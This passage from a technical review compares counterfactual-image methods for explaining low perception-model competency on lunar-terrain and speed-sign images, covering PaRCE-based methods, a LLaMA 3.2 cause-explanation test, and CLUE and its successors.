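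| Schiller and colleagues | One, from two estimators | Four or five | A second measure |

None of these four papers makes the full comparison. Jeong and colleagues come closest, since they combine every measure with every attribution method, but they compute their vacuity and dissonance maps with different formulas. The difference between the two maps therefore reflects both the change in measure and the change in formula. Computing the gradients of vacuity and dissonance directly would avoid this, since both are functions of the network's output.

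The lunar images would suit the comparison well because Pohland and Tomlin have already marked the unfamiliar pixels by hand. The remaining steps are to ask several people to mark the ambiguous ground in the same images and to train an ensemble on the terrain classes.

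## Explaining low competency that has no location in the image

Marking pixels as ambiguous or unfamiliar helps only if the problem is confined to part of the image. If the rover's camera overexposes a view of ordinary terrain, every pixel is too bright, and a perfect region map would mark the whole image. The map would look the same if the view had too much contrast or saturation, heavy noise, or coarse pixelation, so an engineer couldn't tell from it what to fix.

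In practice, a competency map may not show a problem that affects the whole image. Suppose an overexposed image is divided into 20 segments. A perturbation map hides one segment at a time, which leaves the other 19 overexposed, so the score hardly changes and the map is nearly blank. Regional PaRCE predicts each hidden segment from surroundings that are also too bright, so it may predict the segment well and score it as familiar.

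A counterfactual image resembles the original, but the model would be competent on it. For the overexposed view, it should show the same terrain in normal light, so a viewer can compare the two. Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, illustrate the advantage over heatmaps with coloured digits. Their normal images show either a red digit or a 1 of any colour. When the input is a green 7, a heatmap highlights the horizontal bar that distinguishes it from a 1. Their counterfactuals either erase the bar or make the 7 red. The heatmap cannot show that changing the colour would also make the image normal.

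### Five ways to make a counterfactual

*Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* compares five methods that all aim for a high PaRCE score $\hat\rho$. Let $f(X)$ be the classifier's feature vector for image $X$, and let $g$ and $h$ be the encoder and decoder of PaRCE's autoencoder. The image's latent code is $z = g(X)$.

Image gradient descent (IGD) changes the pixels step by step to minimise

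$$-\hat\rho(X') + \gamma\, d(X, X')$$

where $X'$ is the counterfactual, $d$ measures how different the two images look, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of that difference. Feature gradient descent (FGD) also changes the pixels, but it penalises changes in the classifier's features instead:

$$-\hat\rho(X') + \gamma\, d\big(f(X), f(X')\big)$$

Latent gradient descent (LGD) changes the latent code and decodes the result, so that $X' = h(z')$. Its loss is

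$$-\hat\rho\big(h(z')\big) + \gamma\, d(z, z')$$

In the last two losses, $d$ is the negative cosine similarity. All three searches start from the original image or its code and stop when the score passes a threshold or they reach the step limit.

The other two methods need no search. Autoencoder reconstruction (Reco) uses $X' = h(g(X))$, because an autoencoder trained on familiar images tends to output familiar-looking ones. Latent nearest neighbours (LNN) finds the image in PaRCE's calibration set whose latent code is closest to $z$ and decodes that code.

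### Invisible changes and realistic ones

Pohland and Tomlin tested the methods on 600 low-competency lunar images and 600 low-competency images of speed-limit signs. Each set had 100 images for each of six known causes. One cause was spatial. The lunar images showed astronauts and human-made structures, and the signs showed an unfamiliar limit of 20 km/h. For the other five causes, they took images with high scores and altered the brightness, contrast, saturation, noise or pixelation.

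In the table, success is the share of counterfactuals with a high PaRCE score. Perceptual loss measures how visibly a counterfactual differs from the original image. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the statistics of a set of images are from those of real images, so a lower value means more realistic images.

| Method | Lunar: success | Lunar: perceptual loss | Lunar: FID | Signs: success | Signs: perceptual loss | Signs: FID |
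|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0% | 0 | 10.8 | 0% | 0 | 29.8 |
| IGD | 80.0% | 0.02 | 12.4 | 98.3% | 0.01 | 83.6 |
| FGD | 81.3% | 0.13 | 11.0 | 95.8% | 0.02 | 80.1 |
| Reco | 88.7% | 0.59 | 2.6 | 74.7% | 0.49 | 8.7 |
| LGD | 98.3% | 0.59 | 2.6 | 100% | 0.47 | 8.5 |
| LNN | 99.5% | 0.60 | 2.5 | 91.3% | 0.53 | 9.2 |

IGD barely changes how the signs look, yet it raises the score above the threshold for almost all of them. An overexposed sign still looks overexposed afterward, so a viewer can't learn from the new image why the original scored low. The result does reveal a weakness in the score, which can be high for an image that still has the original problem. The classifier's features change a lot, with a cosine similarity of 0.54 between the old and new feature vectors. This is about the same as for LGD (0.56), which redraws the whole sign. The altered signs are also much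 less realistic than the originals, as in adversarial examples, where tiny pixel changes fool a classifier.

Reco, LGD and LNN produce realistic images that differ visibly from the originals. In the published examples, they often correct the actual problem by removing the noise, restoring normal brightness or replacing the 2 in "20" with a familiar digit. LNN changes the image the most because it starts from a different one. On the signs, the cosine similarity between the old and new latent codes is 0.58 for LNN and 0.88 for LGD. LNN's FID is low partly because Pohland and Tomlin measure realism against the same calibration images that LNN decodes.

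LGD is the most reliable method overall, but it takes 1.0 seconds per lunar image and 4.3 seconds per sign image. Reco and LNN take less than 0.02 seconds on either data set, so they would suit a vehicle better.

A high success rate shows only that PaRCE gives the counterfactual a high score, not that the classifier labels it correctly. For five of the six causes, a stricter test would be easy because the unaltered image is known. One could check how closely each counterfactual resembles that image and whether the classifier labels both correctly.

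### Asking a language model for the cause

Pohland and Tomlin then asked LLaMA 3.2, an 11-billion-parameter language model that accepts images, to explain each low score in one sentence. The prompt described the classifier's training data and the competency estimator, and included either the original image alone or the original beside a counterfactual from Reco, LGD or LNN. They judged by hand whether each explanation named the true cause. The ranges in the table cover the three counterfactual methods.

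| True cause | Lunar: original only | Lunar: with counterfactual | Signs: original only | Signs: with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object or digit | 8% | 21–28% | 2% | 0–1% |
| Brightness | 1% | 7–10% | 4% | 12–21% |
| Contrast | 6% | 8–13% | 0% | 1–3% |
| Saturation | 1% | 7–14% | 0% | 11–14% |
| Noise | 6% | 73–82% | 10% | 64–74% |
| Pixelation | 91% | 77–87% | 98% | 81% |
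| Average | 19% | 35–37% | 19% | 29–31% |

The figures for pixelation without a counterfactual are probably high because LLaMA defaults to that answer. In the published examples, it also called an overexposed sign and a noisy image pixelated. Always answering "pixelation" would be right 17% of the time, close to the 19% LLaMA achieved from the original image alone.

Counterfactuals clearly help with noise, which accounts for at least 65% of the net improvement for every method and data set. They help somewhat with astronauts and buildings but not with the unfamiliar digit. A counterfactual that turns "20" into "30" is useful only to someone who notices that 20 isn't in the list of training classes. For brightness, contrast and saturation, the explanations are still wrong at least 79% of the time. Some are backwards, giving low contrast as the cause when the contrast was too high.

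LLaMA 3.2 is small and old by 2026 standards, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models could do. The comparison between results with and without counterfactuals is more informative than the absolute accuracy.

Pohland and Tomlin fine-tuned LLaMA on 3,000 further images, 500 per cause, each paired with a stock explanation such as "The original image is over-saturated." Average accuracy rose to between 96% and 100%, and the counterfactuals no longer helped. For brightness on the lunar images, accuracy was 90% with the original image alone and 81% to 84% with a counterfactual.

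The fine-tuned model is in effect a classifier for six known causes. It may recognise over-saturation in a way that has no connection to the competency score, and it hasn't learned to explain a seventh cause, such as dust on the lens. Counterfactuals are more useful when nobody has listed the causes in advance, but this test doesn't cover that case.

### What the result owes to the measure

All six causes make an image differ from the training data. None of the test images is a familiar but ambiguous view, such as a crater rim. Reco would probably not help with such a view, because an autoencoder trained on crater rims should reproduce it, including the ambiguity.

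Reco also has an advantage in the test because its output images come from PaRCE's own autoencoder. The autoencoder should easily reconstruct them a second time, which raises the familiarity estimate. Reco's failures may therefore come mostly from the softmax factor, for instance when the digit on a reconstructed sign is hard to read.

LGD can correct both factors of PaRCE, but it may stop too early. In the earlier example of a view with a crater rim and an astronaut, removing the astronaut raised the score from 0.11 to 0.539. If the threshold is 0.5, the search can stop there, and the counterfactual doesn't show that the ground was ambiguous. If the threshold is 0.8, the search must change the rim too, but the viewer can't tell which change addressed which source of uncertainty.

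Separate measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty could produce two counterfactuals for this view. Raising familiarity would remove the astronaut and keep the rim. Lowering the aleatoric estimate would turn the rim into something unambiguously smooth ground or unambiguously a crater edge, and could keep the astronaut.

Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, give the example of changing a handwritten 9 into a 4. The result may not look like a normal 4 if its epistemic uncertainty is high, and it may look like something between a 4 and a 9 if its aleatoric uncertainty is high. A good counterfactual therefore needs low values of both, even when it is meant to explain only one.

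Their method does this using an ensemble's average prediction. Suppose the average probability of "4" reaches 0.95 and only one other class is possible. The total entropy is then 0.199 nats, so neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic part can exceed that. The method changes one influential pixel at a time and uses no autoencoder.

### CLUE and its successors

Pohland and Tomlin believe their work is the first to use counterfactual images to explain low confidence, but Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, had already done so for predictive entropy. Their method, CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder. In the notation used here, it minimises

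$$H\big(h(z')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert h(z') - X\rVert_1$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction for the decoded image. This is very similar to LGD. The main differences are that CLUE lowers entropy instead of raising competency, and that it compares images instead of latent codes.

The choice of measure determines which images need explaining. If every network in an ensemble confidently labels an astronaut as smooth ground, the entropy is near zero, so CLUE has almost no uncertainty to explain. PaRCE may still give the image a low competency score.

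Antorán and colleagues also found that following the entropy gradient in pixel space can produce a noisy, meaningless image with low entropy. IGD has the same problem, and it occurred here even though their Bayesian network averaged predictions over 300 sets of weights. Schut and colleagues report better results from pixel changes, perhaps because they change single pixels in small steps and can also train the ensemble on adversarial examples.

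Searching in latent space solves this problem but makes it harder to see what the measure contributes. The decoder generates every candidate, so candidates tend to look like training data whichever measure guides the search. Even a purely aleatoric measure might therefore remove the astronaut. Antorán and colleagues found that low-capacity autoencoders reduced the entropy of uncertain digits just by reconstructing them. The resulting counterfactuals highlighted details the autoencoder couldn't reproduce, and these details were largely unrelated to the classifier's uncertainty.

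The lunar results may have the same problem. Reco and LGD have the same perceptual loss of 0.59, so reconstruction probably causes most of the visible change and the search for higher competency adds little. Comparing LGD's image with the plain reconstruction, instead of the original, would isolate what the search changed. Measuring how much the autoencoder alters images on which the classifier is already competent would also help.

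CLUE can use any differentiable uncertainty estimate, but its standard version for classifiers uses total entropy, which combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues evaluate its effect on each separately. They train a generative model on real data and treat it as the true source of new data, so the correct label probabilities are known. They then measure how much a counterfactual lowers the true label entropy, for aleatoric uncertainty, and the classifier's error, for epistemic uncertainty. Their score runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) and also penalises large changes to the image. On handwritten digits, CLUE scores 0.27 for aleatoric and 0.26 for epistemic uncertainty, compared with 0.68 and 0.66 for a single step along the gradient.

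They also apply CLUE to ordinary networks, which have no epistemic estimate, and describe the results as explaining noise uncertainty alone. This is the closest they come to an aleatoric counterfactual, but a single network's entropy on an unfamiliar image may not reflect ambiguity. Liznerski and colleagues give a clearer example of a counterfactual for a single source of uncertainty, because they lower only an anomaly score. Their generator learns several distinct ways to make an image look normal, and other parts of its loss favour small changes and realistic results.

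The CLUE study, unlike the lunar one, included a test with people. Antorán and colleagues showed graduate students one case a model was uncertain about and a similar case it was certain about, then asked whether the model would be certain about a third. The cases were rows of data on law students and criminal defendants. Participants were right 82% of the time with CLUE's examples, compared with 62% for pairs chosen by people or at random and 53% for the gradient step. Nearly all the advantage came from cases where the model was certain, on which accuracy was 71% with CLUE and at most 38% with the other methods. These results support using counterfactuals to explain uncertainty, but not specifically for images.

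CLUE's successors address its slowness and its limit of one counterfactual. *δ-CLUE* (2021) searches from several starting points within a fixed distance of the original input's latent code to produce a set of counterfactuals. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) adds ∇-CLUE, which rewards differences within the set. An ambiguous digit might become a clear 7 in one image and a clear 9 in another. For a crater rim, such a pair would show the ambiguity better than either image alone.

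Their third method, GLAM-CLUE, learns one shift in latent space for a whole group of uncertain images. It takes 0.024 seconds per digit, compared with 4.7 for CLUE. A shared shift might suit brightness or contrast especially well, since the same correction could apply to every overexposed view. Ley and colleagues also tried nearest neighbours, which had low uncertainty but were much further from the original, as with LNN on the signs. δ-CLUE and ∇-CLUE still minimise total entropy, while GLAM-CLUE only uses it to divide images into certain and uncertain groups. *Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty* (2024) also aims at a general description, but it generates examples of images that a classifier is uncertain about.

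Counterfactuals might eventually correct predictions as well as explain them. Pohland and Tomlin suggest that a system could adjust an image's brightness before classifying it. On handwritten digits, Antorán and colleagues found that classifying the counterfactual sometimes produced fewer errors than classifying the original. For the rover, classifying the counterfactual would be reasonable if the original view was overexposed, but dangerous if the counterfactual had removed an astronaut. A familiarity score is low in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. A region map might, because it should mark the astronaut but has no particular region to mark in the overexposed view.
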